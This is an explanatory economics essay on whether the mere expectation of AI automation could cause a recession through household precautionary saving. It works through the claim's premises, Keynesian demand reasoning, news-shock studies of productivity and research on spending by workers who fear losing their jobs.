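# Can the expectation of AI automation cause a recession?

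## The claim and the economics behind it

If enough workers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) will take their jobs or push down their pay, they may save more while they are still employed. They would then spend less, and other people may lose their jobs as a result. The expectation of automation would then cause a recession, a broad fall in output and employment lasting more than a few months, whether or not the automation ever happened. Most economic research on automation studies a later stage, when machines or software have already taken over part of the work, and looks at what happens to jobs and wages.

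Robert Shiller, a Yale economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2013, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2026 with a New York Times essay, which The Salt Lake Tribune ran as *We have to stop freaking out about A.I.* (2026). He worries less about the technology than about the fear it produces. When millions of people base decisions about houses and schools on gloomy expectations, he wrote, "there is a risk that fear can actually help birth the reality." Roytburg's Fortune article, *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy* (2026), summed up the essay with the phrase "self-fulfilling prophesy." The phrase fits only loosely, because fear could cause the unemployment people dreaded without causing any of the automation.

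Shiller does not spell out the steps between frightened households and a shrinking economy, and the process could stop at several of them. A gloomier piece from earlier in the year has a similar gap. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional investors' memo, dated June 2028, in which AI has pushed American unemployment above 10 per cent. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) objected that it used no explicit model, so readers could not see which assumptions produced the crash. For the claim about expectations, the assumptions are these:

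1. News about AI makes many workers expect lower or riskier income than they expected before.
2. Those workers cut their spending now.
3. Extra spending by owners of capital and by firms building AI does not make up the difference.
4. Interest rates, prices and government budgets do not offset the shortfall that remains.

All four conditions have to hold, and the cut in spending has to be large. Suppose an economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent in a year. Consumer spending makes up roughly two-thirds of American output, so if the worried households account for half of that spending, they must cut it by about 6 per cent to cancel the year's growth, before any knock-on effects and with nothing offsetting the cut. A smaller cut would slow the economy without shrinking it.

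### Spending, income and saving

Suppose a programmer reads that AI will soon write most code. She still has her job and her full salary, but she decides to keep her old car for two more years instead of buying a new one for $40,000 this spring, as she had planned. Economists call this an anticipation effect, a change in behaviour caused by the expectation of a future event.

Her $40,000 would have been income for a dealer, a carmaker and their employees. Aggregate demand is the total of such spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. Potential output is what the economy would produce if everyone who wanted work at the going wage had it. If aggregate demand drops below potential output, a demand-driven downturn follows, in which output and jobs fall even though the factories and skills remain.

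The first cut in spending also lowers other people's incomes, so they spend less too. How much less depends on the marginal propensity to consume, which is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. If that share is one half, the people who lose income from a $10 billion cut spend $5 billion less, the people who would have received that money spend $2.5 billion less, and so on, until the total drop in spending approaches $20 billion. In general, the total is the first cut divided by one minus the marginal propensity to consume. Taxes and imports absorb part of each round, so the actual total is usually smaller.

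The British economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that a decision to save, like the programmer's decision to keep her $40,000, does not by itself lead firms to invest. He was rejecting a view he thought nearly universal, that extra saving lowers the interest rate and cheaper loans then lead firms to build more, which would replace the spending lost on the car. In his example, a person who saves by not having dinner today does not at the same time order a dinner or a pair of boots for next year. The cook loses a customer and the bootmaker gains none, so neither has a reason to buy equipment. The saver can also become wealthier without anyone building something new, because she can buy an existing share from somebody else or hold money.

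The programmer fits this description well. She is saving as a precaution and has not told any carmaker that she will buy a car in 2029. But Keynes's reasoning depends on what firms expect to sell, and the news that frightened her may well have raised the expectations of firms that build data centres. His argument shows that her saving need not become investment, though investment could still rise for other reasons.

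Saving and investment always match in national accounts, which can make this confusing. Keynes wrote that for the whole community, the two are "merely different aspects of the same thing." At first, they match because accountants record the unsold car as the dealer's investment in inventory. The dealer did not want that investment, so he orders one fewer car, the factory cuts a shift, and its workers earn less and save less. If no other investment rises, total income falls and total saving ends up no higher than before.

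Quick price changes could interrupt this process. If every price and wage could move overnight, the dealer would discount the car until somebody bought it, and the factory's workers would accept lower pay that still bought about as much as before. In practice, employers rarely cut dollar wages, and contracts fix rents and loan repayments in dollars, so a firm facing weak sales tends to cut hours or staff first. In the model of an AI slump in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), employment can fall below the amount of work people want because wages adjust slowly. Slow price cuts can make things worse for a while, since a buyer who expects a cheaper car next year has another reason to wait.

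### How a household spreads its spending

In the standard theory, households dislike sharp swings in their standard of living, so they base this year's spending on what they expect to earn over many years. In the simplest version, which ignores interest and pensions, a household sets this year's spending by adding its wealth to all the income it still expects and dividing the total by the number of years the money must last.

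If the programmer earns $100,000 a year after tax, has no savings, and expects 20 more years of work and 20 years of retirement, she can spend $50,000 a year. Suppose she then comes to believe there is a one-in-four chance that her pay will fall by 30 per cent from the sixth year onwards. She could lose $30,000 a year for 15 years, or $450,000, so her expected loss is a quarter of that, $112,500. Spreading this loss over 40 years lowers her spending by about $2,800 a year, or 5.6 per cent, starting today. If she were certain of the pay cut, her spending would fall by 22.5 per cent.

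That sum covers only the fall in her average expected income. People who face a risk often save more than the average loss would justify, which economists call precautionary saving. Households can also postpone buying cars, furniture and kitchens without much discomfort, so the programmer's spending may fall by $40,000 in the year she skips the car and recover when she buys it.

The same formula gives reasons to doubt the claim. If she holds shares in a pension fund and AI raises their price, her wealth rises while her expected wages fall. If she thinks AI will make her more productive and better paid, she may spend more, which is the usual response in economic theory to good news about productivity. Many households cannot follow the formula because they live hand to mouth, with little room to save or borrow, so news about pay in 2032 may hardly change what they buy this month. The anticipation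 effect therefore depends mostly on people who can save or borrow.

### What central banks and budgets normally do

When spending weakens, a central bank usually cuts its short-term interest rate. Car loans and mortgages get cheaper, saving pays less, and firms find more projects worth borrowing for. Even if the programmer keeps her old car, a cheaper loan may persuade her neighbour to replace his. The bank aims for the natural interest rate, which is the real (inflation-adjusted) rate at which spending matches potential output.

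Fear of automation lowers the natural rate, because frightened people need lower interest rates before they will spend. Enthusiasm about AI can raise it by encouraging investment. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a February 2026 speech, *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*, that firms were already investing heavily in data centres and chips in anticipation of productivity gains, and that this could have raised the neutral rate, her term for the long-run natural rate. The same belief about the future can therefore push the rate in both directions, and the central bank has a shortfall in spending to deal with only if fear reduces spending by more than this investment adds.

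Even then, the central bank can cut interest rates, unless it notices the problem too late or rates are already near zero, below which it cannot readily cut them. Cook also warned that rate cuts might not fix unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. Her warning applies to workers whose old jobs have disappeared while the economy is booming. Rate cuts are best suited to a downturn caused by too little spending.

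Government budgets also soften a downturn, because tax bills fall and benefit payments rise when incomes drop. In this example, that support starts only after the factory has cut its shift. The programmer is still on full pay, so she owes the same income tax as last year and cannot claim unemployment benefit.

### Claims that sound similar

Much of the writing on AI and recessions is about automation that has already happened. For example, an insurer replaces a claims handler with an AI system, and she cancels her holiday because her wages have stopped. In Fornaro and Wolf's model of this situation, workers spend everything they earn while owners of capital save part of their income, so a shift of income from wages to profits weakens demand if the central bank does nothing. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds a reason for firms to automate too much: the firm that automates keeps the whole saving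 on wages, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

These models leave out the period that matters here, when people expect the technology but it hasn't yet arrived. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the new technology comes as a surprise, and people foresee its effects only after that. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) omits expectations entirely, and acknowledges among its limitations that beliefs about AI's direction are "a dominant force in the real story." Such models can be right about layoffs but explain very little about the programmer's case.

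Real events will mix the two effects, because workers who keep their jobs may fear for them when a colleague is dismissed. Layoffs drive most of Citrini Research's scenario, but at one point professionals who are still employed begin "spending like they might be next." One workable test is whether a person's own income has already fallen and, if so, why. The claims handler is responding to realised automation and the programmer to anticipated automation. A car salesman who loses commission because the programmer doesn't buy a car has lost real income, but his loss belongs to the anticipation effect because it came from the programmer's expectations and not from a machine taking his work.

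The collapse of an AI investment boom would start from the opposite belief, that AI will earn less than investors had hoped. An electrician wiring a data centre, for example, could lose his contract because investors had changed their minds. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, included such a bust among his scenarios. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, said that if AI disappoints, the main risk moves from the labour market to the financial sector. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* describes two ways a bust would reach the wider economy: investment in construction and equipment would fall, and shareholders would spend less because they felt poorer. Rosalsky (2026), in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?*, raises the possibility that a bust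 causes a downturn, which then speeds up automation. Newspapers might well call any of these an AI recession, but workers' fear of being replaced would not have started it.

*Permanent unemployment* is a claim about where the economy ends up. For example, a translator loses her clients and never again finds work that pays a living wage. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives an extreme version, a parable about an island that produces fish and coconuts. Machines take over both trades, the workers earn nothing, and the owners want only 200 units of food in total, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand idle. The parable assumes full automation and owners who want nothing more. A recession caused by expectations requires neither, and it could end when people calm down or a central bank acts. Permanent job loss can also occur without a recession, as in Barr's "jobless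 boom", where output grows quickly while a large part of the population becomes unemployable.

### What would count for or against each premise

The useful evidence on the premise that *workers expect lower or riskier income* is what people say about their own future pay and job security. Polls about the country as a whole are weak support, because someone can believe that AI will destroy millions of jobs and still feel safe in her own. Evidence for the premise would be that workers with high AI exposure (a score of how much of an occupation's work AI could do) became more pessimistic about their own prospects after major AI news, compared with similar workers in less exposed jobs. Steady or rising expectations among the exposed workers would count against it.

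News is hard to measure because one announcement can signal higher productivity and also leave people less certain about who will gain. Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, points out that these signals can push the economy in different directions, so a study that doesn't separate them may miss the effect of uncertainty.

A researcher testing whether *workers cut spending now* would want bank or card records for people whose pay has not changed. The premise gains support if people who grew more worried about AI then spent less than comparable people who did not. If the worried group told a survey that they meant to save but kept spending as before, the premise loses some support. A rise in the national saving rate would be weak evidence, because tariffs, house prices or general bad news could also cause it.

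Even a clear result for individuals would not show whether *other spending makes up the difference*. That requires evidence on the whole economy, including shareholders' consumption and firms' investment. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman argued against Citrini Research that people hurt by AI would spend less, but lower prices would raise other people's real incomes and spending. He made an exception for the case where the losers have so much debt that they must cut their spending by far more than the winners increase theirs. His argument applies once AI has lowered prices. Until then, the offset has to come from share prices, borrowing and investment. The premise that other spending won't make up the difference would look strong if total private spending fell after AI news while interest rates stayed the same, and weak if data centres and richer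 shareholders kept it up. The total should exclude imported equipment, because a server made abroad adds to American investment but not to American output.

The premise that *policy and prices do not offset the shortfall* would gain support if unemployment rose, inflation slowed and spending stayed weak after the central bank had cut rates as far as it could, or if it cut too late to prevent the damage. A quick recovery after ordinary rate cuts would count against the premise. If spending never fell short, the premise would remain untested.

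## Why news of higher productivity usually raises spending

The programmer took the news about AI as a warning about her own pay. But the same news implies that the economy will be able to produce more with the workers and equipment it has. Economists have studied how people react to advance news of such gains for more than two decades, and most of that research finds that people start spending more before the gains arrive. This research is the best argument against the idea that expecting automation could cause a recession, because it covers the same period, between the news and the arrival of the technology, and draws on decades of American data.

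A news shock is information that arrives today about future productivity, usually measured as total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. The idea that such news could drive booms and slumps goes back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1927. Beaudry and Portier revived it in *Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations* (2004) by looking for movements in share prices that were followed by higher productivity but came with no change in productivity at the time. They interpreted these movements as investors reacting to early news of new technology. Consumption, investment and hours worked all rose a few years before productivity did, and Beaudry and Portier attributed about half of the economy's ordinary ups and downs to these news shocks.

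### Why people and firms would spend early

Suppose the programmer believes AI will make her more valuable, and expects her $100,000 salary to be 10 per cent higher from the sixth year onwards. The raise gives her an extra $150,000 in total. Spread over 40 years, like the pay cut she feared earlier, that lets her spend $3,750 more every year, or 7.5 per cent more than before. Economists call this a wealth effect, and she can start spending more today, before her salary rises.

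Firms also have a reason to spend before the technology arrives. Better technology makes machines more profitable, and offices, power lines and data centres take years to build, so a firm that wants the capacity ready in time has to order it now.

In the simplest economic model, good news about the future causes a recession today despite these two effects (Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2009, *Can News about the Future Drive the Business Cycle?*). Until the technology arrives, output depends only on existing equipment and the hours people work. People who feel richer want to consume more, but they also want more time off, so hours and output fall. If the economy used to produce 100 units, consume 80 and invest 20, it might now produce 99 and consume 81, which leaves only 18 to invest.

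In that recession, unlike the one Shiller worries about, consumption rises and output falls only because people choose to work less. In the same model, bad news about future productivity makes people consume less, work more and save the difference. Their saving pays for investment, and output rises. Fear can't cause a slump in this model because wages and interest rates adjust until somebody buys everything people want to produce. So the model isn't evidence against the claim that fear can cause a slump, since it rules out weak demand by assumption.

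Jaimovich and Rebelo wanted a model in which good news causes a boom, and they made three changes to get one:

- Firms can run their existing machines harder, so output can rise before the new technology arrives.
- Changing the pace of investment quickly is expensive, so a firm that will want much more equipment in two years starts increasing its orders now.
- People who feel richer do not cut their hours much in the short run. In support, they cite a study of lottery winners, in which prizes of $15,000 a year for 20 years had no effect on how much people worked.

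In a simple test of the model, everyone learns in the first period that productivity will be permanently 1 per cent higher from the third period. Consumption, investment, hours and output all rise in the first two periods, before productivity does. In theory, then, such news can cause either a boom or a slump in output, depending on how people and firms adjust, but consumption rises in both cases.

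They also compared investment by large American companies in the S&P 500 with analysts' forecasts of their earnings growth. Between 1985 and 2004, a period that includes the dot-com boom and bust, investment tended to rise and fall with the forecasts (a correlation of 0.60) but had a weak negative correlation with the companies' actual earnings (−0.21). The correlation with forecasts is what one would expect if optimism raised investment, but it doesn't prove that it did.

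### Finding news in old data

No data series measures news about productivity directly, so economists have to infer it. They usually use a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predicts the value of each variable, such as consumption or hours worked, this quarter from the recent values of all the variables. Whatever the equations fail to predict is a surprise, and it is hard to tell which surprises reflect news about technology.

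Barsky and Sims (2011), in *News Shocks and Business Cycles*, started from a simple description of how technology changes:

ln A(t) = ln A(t−1) + e₁(t) + e₂(t−j)

A is the level of technology in quarter t, e₁ is an unexpected improvement, and e₂ is an improvement that people learned about j quarters earlier. News that arrives today therefore can't change today's technology. Barsky and Sims took weighted combinations of the surprises in all their variables and excluded any that moved with the current surprise in TFP. From the rest, they chose the one that best accounted for unexpected movements in TFP over the next ten years. Economists call this kind of method *max-share* because it maximises the share of later productivity movements that the news explains.

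For example, suppose consumption and share prices jumped in 1985 in a way the equations couldn't explain, while TFP stayed flat and then rose until 1990. The method would tend to treat the 1985 jump as good news.

If share prices and data-centre construction jump in 2026, researchers can't confirm that the jump reflected real news about AI until the productivity gains appear in the data, which may take a decade. Until then, a boom caused by news about technology can look just like one caused by cheap credit or general optimism.

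Using American data from 1960 to 2007, Barsky and Sims found that good news about future total factor productivity (TFP) raised consumption by about 0.2 per cent straight away. Output, hours worked and investment fell at first and recovered as TFP began to rise, much as in the simplest model. Share prices and consumer confidence rose immediately.

Barsky and Sims disagree with Beaudry and Portier partly about what counts as news. TFP took three to four years to respond to the shock that Beaudry and Portier identified, and about a third of TFP's movements over the business cycle remained unexplained. Barsky and Sims thought this made it hard to call the shock news about technology. The shock they identified affected TFP sooner and, combined with surprise improvements, left less than 5 per cent of those movements unexplained.

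Barsky and Sims measured consumption as spending on services and non-durable goods, which leaves out cars, furniture and appliances. Barsky, Basu and Lee report in *Whither News Shocks?* that purchases of durable goods typically fall at first after good news, even though total consumption rises. A drop in car sales after an AI announcement would therefore be poor evidence that workers were frightened, because car sales may also drop after good news.

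Barsky and Sims also asked whether productivity news had caused recessions. They calculated how output would have moved around each of six American recessions if news had been the only thing affecting the economy. In four of them, output would have been rising. In the other two, those of 1973–75 and 1980, news accounted for little of the fall. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that disappointing productivity news regularly causes recessions. It is weaker evidence about fear of automation, since workers can fear a technology because it will be productive.

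### Dating the news with patents

Researchers can use patent applications to identify news about future productivity without inferring it from later productivity. Inventors who apply for patents announce something that may become useful in a few years, and the filing date records when they applied.

Firms also file more patents when business is good, so *When Creativity Strikes* (Miranda-Agrippino, Hacioglu and Bluwstein, 2020) takes American patent applications from 1981 onwards and removes the part predictable from earlier applications, from professional forecasts of unemployment, inflation, investment and profits, and from changes in taxes and interest rates. The paper treats the remainder as a noisy measure of technology news and uses it to identify surprises in that news in a VAR with 16 variables.

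Total factor productivity hardly moved for the first few years after the news. Consumption rose immediately, while output and investment changed little at first and then peaked after about two years, with output up by almost half a per cent and investment by about 1.5 per cent. The expansion happened well before any substantial gain in productivity, so it must have come largely from people's expectations.

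Share prices jumped immediately, but consumers became more pessimistic. Hours and real wages dipped for a couple of quarters, perhaps because firms held back while they switched to the new technology. Households responded by expecting more unemployment. *Great Expectations* (2019), a post by the same researchers on the Bank of England's staff blog, says that consumers "only seem to believe what they see." Yet consumption still rose, so a fall in consumer confidence doesn't prove that spending will fall too.

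The one-year interest rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points when the news arrived, as the central bank responded to lower expected inflation. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the good news and the rate cut, and spending might have risen less without the cut.

News also explains much less of the business cycle here than the half that Beaudry and Portier found. The 2020 paper put the share at about 15 per cent for consumption and hours, and the published version, *Patents, News, and Business Cycles*, calls it "modest".

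### The Richmond Fed applies the method to AI

In *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?*, a brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Görtz, Gunn and Lubik (2025) treat the arrival of ChatGPT and similar tools as news about future productivity. To see what past technology news implies for AI, they used quarterly American data from 1984 to 2019 on ten variables: total factor productivity (TFP), GDP, consumption, investment, inventories, employment, real wages, share prices, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They used the max-share method to find the shock that best explained TFP over ten years, then traced what usually followed it.

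Total factor productivity (TFP) does not move in the first quarter, because the method rules that out, and it barely moves for several quarters after that. It starts to rise after two to three years, peaks at around ten years and stays at that level. But share prices rise immediately, and GDP, consumption, investment, employment and inventories rise together soon after the news.

Görtz and colleagues explain this with the wealth effect and the higher expected return on capital. Households borrow against the income they expect and spend more now. Firms meet the extra demand by adding hours and running their equipment harder. They also invest, both to serve today's customers and because they expect new equipment to earn more once the technology spreads. People who feel richer would normally want to work less, but the investment raises wages enough that they work more. Firms also build up inventories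 to meet future demand.

The table compares what four studies found in the first few quarters after good news.

| Study | How the researchers found the news | Consumption | Hours or employment | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaudry and Portier | Share prices | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Barsky and Sims | Later TFP | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Miranda-Agrippino and colleagues | Patent applications | Rises | Falls briefly | Little change |
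| Görtz and colleagues | Later TFP | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Consumption rises in every row of the table, which is the most important result for the claim about frightened households. The studies disagree about hours and investment, even when they identify the news in similar ways. Barsky and Sims used a different period and set of variables from Görtz and colleagues, and either difference could explain the disagreement. We therefore can't be confident that AI news will raise employment straight away.

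Görtz and colleagues call their exercise a thought experiment, and it is best read as one. Their data end three years before ChatGPT appeared, so they estimate the average effect of news about older technologies and assume that people will respond to AI in the same way. They also do not know how much AI will raise TFP, so they can give the direction of the effects but not their size. They could not simply extend the data to the present, because any recent growth in TFP may come from older technologies.

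Their last caveat is that if AI raises productivity by less than people expected, the discovery acts as a bad news shock, which slows the economy and reverses some of the early gains. That would be the AI bust described earlier, which does not start with workers' fear of being replaced.

### What early spending does to prices

If everyone spends the gains before the technology delivers them, the economy has too much demand, and the central bank has to deal with inflation. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), a working paper by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, examines this case. It uses a model of the American economy with many industries that buy from one another, households that work and save, and a central bank that adjusts interest rates. In the model, AI raises productivity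 growth for ten years, and raises it more in industries whose workers are more exposed to AI.

The working paper compares two versions of the same rise in productivity. In the first, nobody anticipates the later gains. Firms can produce more, but households and firms have not yet raised their spending to match, so inflation falls. The central bank cuts its rate at first, then raises it above its starting level as higher incomes and investment bring demand up to match supply. In the second version, households and firms know the gains are coming and want to spend more before the extra goods exist, so inflation rises immediately. Investment takes time to pick up, which suggests that much of the early demand comes from consumers.

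This second version counts strongly against the recession claim, because anticipation creates excess demand that fear would have to cancel before it could cause a shortfall. But the outcome depends on what people anticipate, and the households in this version anticipate higher productivity that benefits them. In a related policy brief, *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) added that demand will also depend on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs.

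The historical evidence on prices doesn't fit the model very well. Barsky and Sims found that inflation fell after good productivity news, and Miranda-Agrippino and colleagues found that prices drifted down over about two years. This may be because firms that expect lower costs later have less reason to raise prices now. Consumption rose in both studies, which makes weak demand a less likely explanation.

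More recent data on AI itself give some support to the BIS result. Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, estimated that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American inflation between 2007 and 2025, and that the effect has grown recently. The effect is small, and his index of AI activity combines patents, investment and data centres, so it can't separate spending in anticipation of AI from the effects of AI already in use.

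### Whose income the news is about

Everyone in Jaimovich and Rebelo's model is identical, so each person both works and owns an equal share of the machines. If AI moved income from wages to profits, each person's profits would rise by as much as their wages fell. The programmer has a salary and perhaps a small pension fund, so the split between wages and profits matters a great deal to her.

The statistical studies do not assume that people are identical, but they average over many past episodes in which wages usually rose. Barsky and Sims found that real wages rose after good productivity news, and that in the long run they rose by about as much as output. In the patent study, wages fell briefly and then rose. Workers who spent more when they heard the news were, on average, right to do so. These studies can't show how people behave when they learn that productivity will rise and their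 own pay will fall.

The max-share method would count the announcement of a system that replaces half of all translators as good news, because it identifies news by whether it predicts higher TFP, and such a system can raise TFP just as a better electric motor does. If a few past announcements did frighten workers into saving, the average would not show it, because many more did not.

Gazzani and Natoli (2024) address the question more directly in *The macroeconomic effects of AI innovation* by studying AI alone. They scored American patents filed between 1980 and 2019 for their AI content, and followed the economy for five years after the average score rose. Industrial production, employment and wages were higher after about two years. Layoffs increased, but job openings increased by more, and employment did not differ much between industries with high and low AI exposure. However, the employment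 gains went to more educated workers, and wealth inequality widened.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test how people respond to news of labour-saving technology. The patents range from speech recognition to software that finds abnormalities in colonoscopy images, and many of these inventions help workers do their jobs without replacing them. Like the Richmond Fed's data, the patents stop before ChatGPT. None of the studies described here, including Gazzani and Natoli's, separates technology that replaces workers from technology that makes them more productive. A better test would sort patents by whether they take over workers' tasks, then track the spending of people who do those tasks.

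Until someone runs that test, how reassuring the news-shock evidence is depends on the wages people expect. The programmer could reasonably give some weight to both stories about her pay, with a one-in-four chance of a 30 per cent cut from the sixth year and a three-in-four chance of a 10 per cent rise. These cancel on average, so the wealth effect is zero, and whether she buys the car this spring depends on how she responds to the risk.

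## How people spend when they fear losing their jobs

The possible pay cut matters more to the programmer than the possible raise. She might lose her house if her pay fell by 30 per cent, while a 10 per cent raise would buy a better holiday. She therefore has a reason to save even though her expected income hasn't changed. This precautionary saving is the most direct link between fear of AI and weaker spending. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly among people worried about ordinary layoffs.

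### A household with a one-in-five risk

Suppose a household lives for two periods of equal length, now and later. It earns 100 now. Later, it has an 80% chance of earning 100 again and a 20% chance of earning only 40. Savings earn no interest, the household cares equally about both periods, and its satisfaction from spending c is ln(c), the natural logarithm. An extra dollar of spending therefore adds about 1/c to its satisfaction, which is twice as much when it spends 50 as when it spends 100.

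If the household spends c now, it can spend 200 − c later if its income holds up and 140 − c if its income falls. It should save until one more dollar is worth as much now as it can expect that dollar to be worth later:

1/c = 0.8/(200 − c) + 0.2/(140 − c)

Economists call this the first-order condition. It simplifies to c² − 246c + 14,000 = 0. Only the solution c ≈ 89.4 leaves the household something to live on in the bad case, so it spends that amount instead of the 100 it would have spent without the risk.

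Of that 10.6 cut, 6 reflects lower average income. The household can expect to earn 88 later, and if that amount were certain, it would spend 94 in each period. The other 4.6 is extra saving as a precaution, because a household that spent 94 now would have only 46 to spend in the bad case, when a dollar would be worth about twice as much to it as it is now.

A lasting 60 per cent loss of income is a severe assumption. Juelsrud and Wold (2022), in *The importance of job loss risk for individual savings*, found that Norwegians who became unemployed lost an average of 36 per cent of their wages and benefits that year. Losing a job can lower earnings by as much as 20 per cent after 15 to 20 years, according to Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph (2019), in the New York Fed post *Expecting the Unexpected*. If the possible loss in the example is 20 per cent instead of 60, the household spends 97.6 now,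 and precaution accounts for only 0.4 of the cut. Reducing the possible loss to a third therefore reduces the precaution to about a twelfth, which suggests that precautionary saving is mostly a response to the risk of a very large loss.

The programmer's case falls somewhere in between. Suppose she will learn in the sixth year which story about her pay was true. With the same kind of preferences and 40 years of spending to cover, she would spend about $48,800 a year until then instead of $50,000, a purely precautionary cut of 2.3 per cent.

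### Filling the buffer

In the buffer-stock model, which Angus Deaton and Christopher Carroll developed in the early 1990s, people are too impatient to save much for the distant future but also fear running out of money. They aim to keep a certain amount in savings, perhaps three months' pay, and spend freely once they have it.

When people think they are more likely to lose their jobs, they want more savings. A household that takes home $5,000 a month and decides it needs five months' pay in savings instead of three has to save another $10,000. If it does so within a year, its spending falls by a sixth. Once it has the money, its spending returns almost to the old level. A sudden scare could therefore cause a sharp, temporary drop in spending, while a fear that builds over ten years might barely reduce spending in any one year.

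People who fear losing their jobs spend less however much wealth they start with, at least if they can save. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) simulated a household that became more pessimistic about unemployment and found that it spent less at every level of wealth.

People who live hand to mouth may not cut their spending when they expect to earn less years from now, because they already spend less than they would like. For example, a cleaner who earns $2,500 a month, has no savings and expects a raise next year might want to spend $2,700 a month now but be unable to borrow the extra $200. If she hears that AI may lower her pay in 2032, she might want to spend only $2,600, but she will still spend $2,500. She would cut her spending only if the news were bad enough to make her want to spend less than $2,500.

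People who fear losing their jobs should cut back most on cars, furniture and appliances, because these purchases are easy to postpone. Suppose a household likes to own $20,000 worth of such goods and normally spends $2,000 a year replacing what wears out. If it becomes nervous and decides that $19,000 worth is enough, it spends only $1,000 this year, so a 5 per cent cut in what it wants to own halves its purchases.

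Carroll and Dunn (1997), in *Unemployment Expectations, Jumping (S,s) Triggers, and Household Balance Sheets*, modelled how fear of unemployment affects large purchases. In their model, when lenders relaxed borrowing limits and households took on more debt, these purchases became more sensitive to income uncertainty. They suggest that this may help explain why American consumers spent so little during and after the 1990 recession. According to Juelsrud and Wold, Harmenberg and Öberg later estimated that each percentage-point rise in the risk of unemployment reduced spending on durable goods by 0.56 per cent.

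### What people do before they lose a job

Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used about 65,000 yearly observations from a long-running survey of American households to look for people who cut back while still employed. People who would be unemployed the following year had already cut their food spending by 2.7 per cent compared with everyone else. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 0.8 to 4.6 per cent. Their income had not dropped beforehand, so lower pay doesn't explain the cut.

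Most of these people did not yet know they would lose their jobs. Hendren estimated from a separate survey, mainly of workers over 50, that their perceived chance of job loss had risen by only about ten percentage points relative to other people's. They learned most of the rest in the last year before unemployment. A 2.7 per cent cut is a fairly strong response to a ten-point rise in perceived risk, especially for food spending.

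Families also responded by working more. Spouses of workers who put their chance of losing their job above 50 per cent were about two percentage points more likely to have started a job than spouses of workers who saw no risk. That is a large increase relative to the usual rate of 3.9 per cent, and the extra pay would have reduced the need to cut spending.

Hendren's spending result is a limited guide to how people respond to fear of AI, because it comes from people who did become unemployed. They may have had good reasons to worry, such as a failing employer. Many people who fear losing their jobs to AI will keep them, and may have much weaker reasons to worry.

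Precautionary saving should also be visible after a layoff, because workers who feared it and saved in advance should cut their spending less than workers taken by surprise. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that American workers could partly predict their own job losses, but found little sign that spending fell less when they had. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021) reports much the same for Australians, who cut total spending by about 9 per cent when they became unemployed, whether or not they had expected it.

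The New York Fed researchers found more evidence of preparation. Spending fell by 3.5 per cent on average when the head of an American household became unemployed, but by about 5 per cent when the job loss was unexpected. Households that had expected it seemed to cut less, though the estimate for them was imprecise. The newly unemployed were less likely to take holidays or buy electronics or furniture, but no less likely to buy a car, perhaps because they needed one to look for work. The finding about cars doesn't fit the example of the programmer and her old car, although she still has her job and a working car.

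The most direct test is *Expectations and Household Spending* (Hurd and Rohwedder, 2013). Between 2009 and 2013, when American unemployment was high after the financial crisis, the researchers asked the same people every month how likely they were to lose their jobs within a year and how much they had spent. Their simple two-period model predicts that a rise in the risk of job loss from 10 to 20 per cent would cut spending by 16 per cent. The same rise cuts spending by about 5 per cent in the 100/40 example, so the prediction depends heavily on how much income people stand to lose and how much they dislike risk.

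The measured effect was far smaller than 16 per cent. Hurd and Rohwedder could hardly detect any change in total spending, because rent, utilities and car payments stay much the same from month to month. They did find cuts in spending on things people can easily do without. A worker who went from seeing no risk to being certain of losing their job would spend about 14 per cent less on clothing, 12 per cent less on personal care and 11 per cent less on eating out and entertainment. A ten-point rise in perceived risk would reduce spending in each category by a little over 1 per cent.

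People's own accounts suggested a much bigger effect. In November 2008, when unemployment had risen only modestly, 73 per cent of households told Hurd and Rohwedder that they had already reduced their spending because of the crisis, and they reported very large cuts. But people are bad at estimating their total spending, so the researchers switched to detailed monthly questions.

### When a whole occupation is in danger

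AI threatens whole occupations, such as programming or translation, while most layoffs hit particular firms. The closest parallel in this research is the 2014 oil price collapse, which threatened engineers in south-western Norway. Before the collapse, engineers and other highly educated workers had about a 1 per cent chance of losing their jobs in a given year. The risk then rose sixfold for engineers but only moderately for the others.

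Juelsrud and Wold compared the two groups within the same two counties, so both faced falling house prices and general gloom. Engineers who kept their jobs added about $1,300 a year more to their bank deposits than the other workers, an increase of just under 4 per cent. Each percentage-point rise in the risk of job loss raised deposits by 1.4 to 1.7 per cent. The results were similar for the months before unemployment rose, so at least some engineers were saving because of what they expected. The tax records cover savings but not purchases, but the engineers' other assets didn't fall, so the money probably came from lower spending.

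*Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending* (Cotton, Garga and Rohan, 2022) tested, across many American occupations and several decades, whether people who kept their jobs spent less when unemployment rose among others in their occupation. It found no significant effect, even during the recession of 2007 to 2009.

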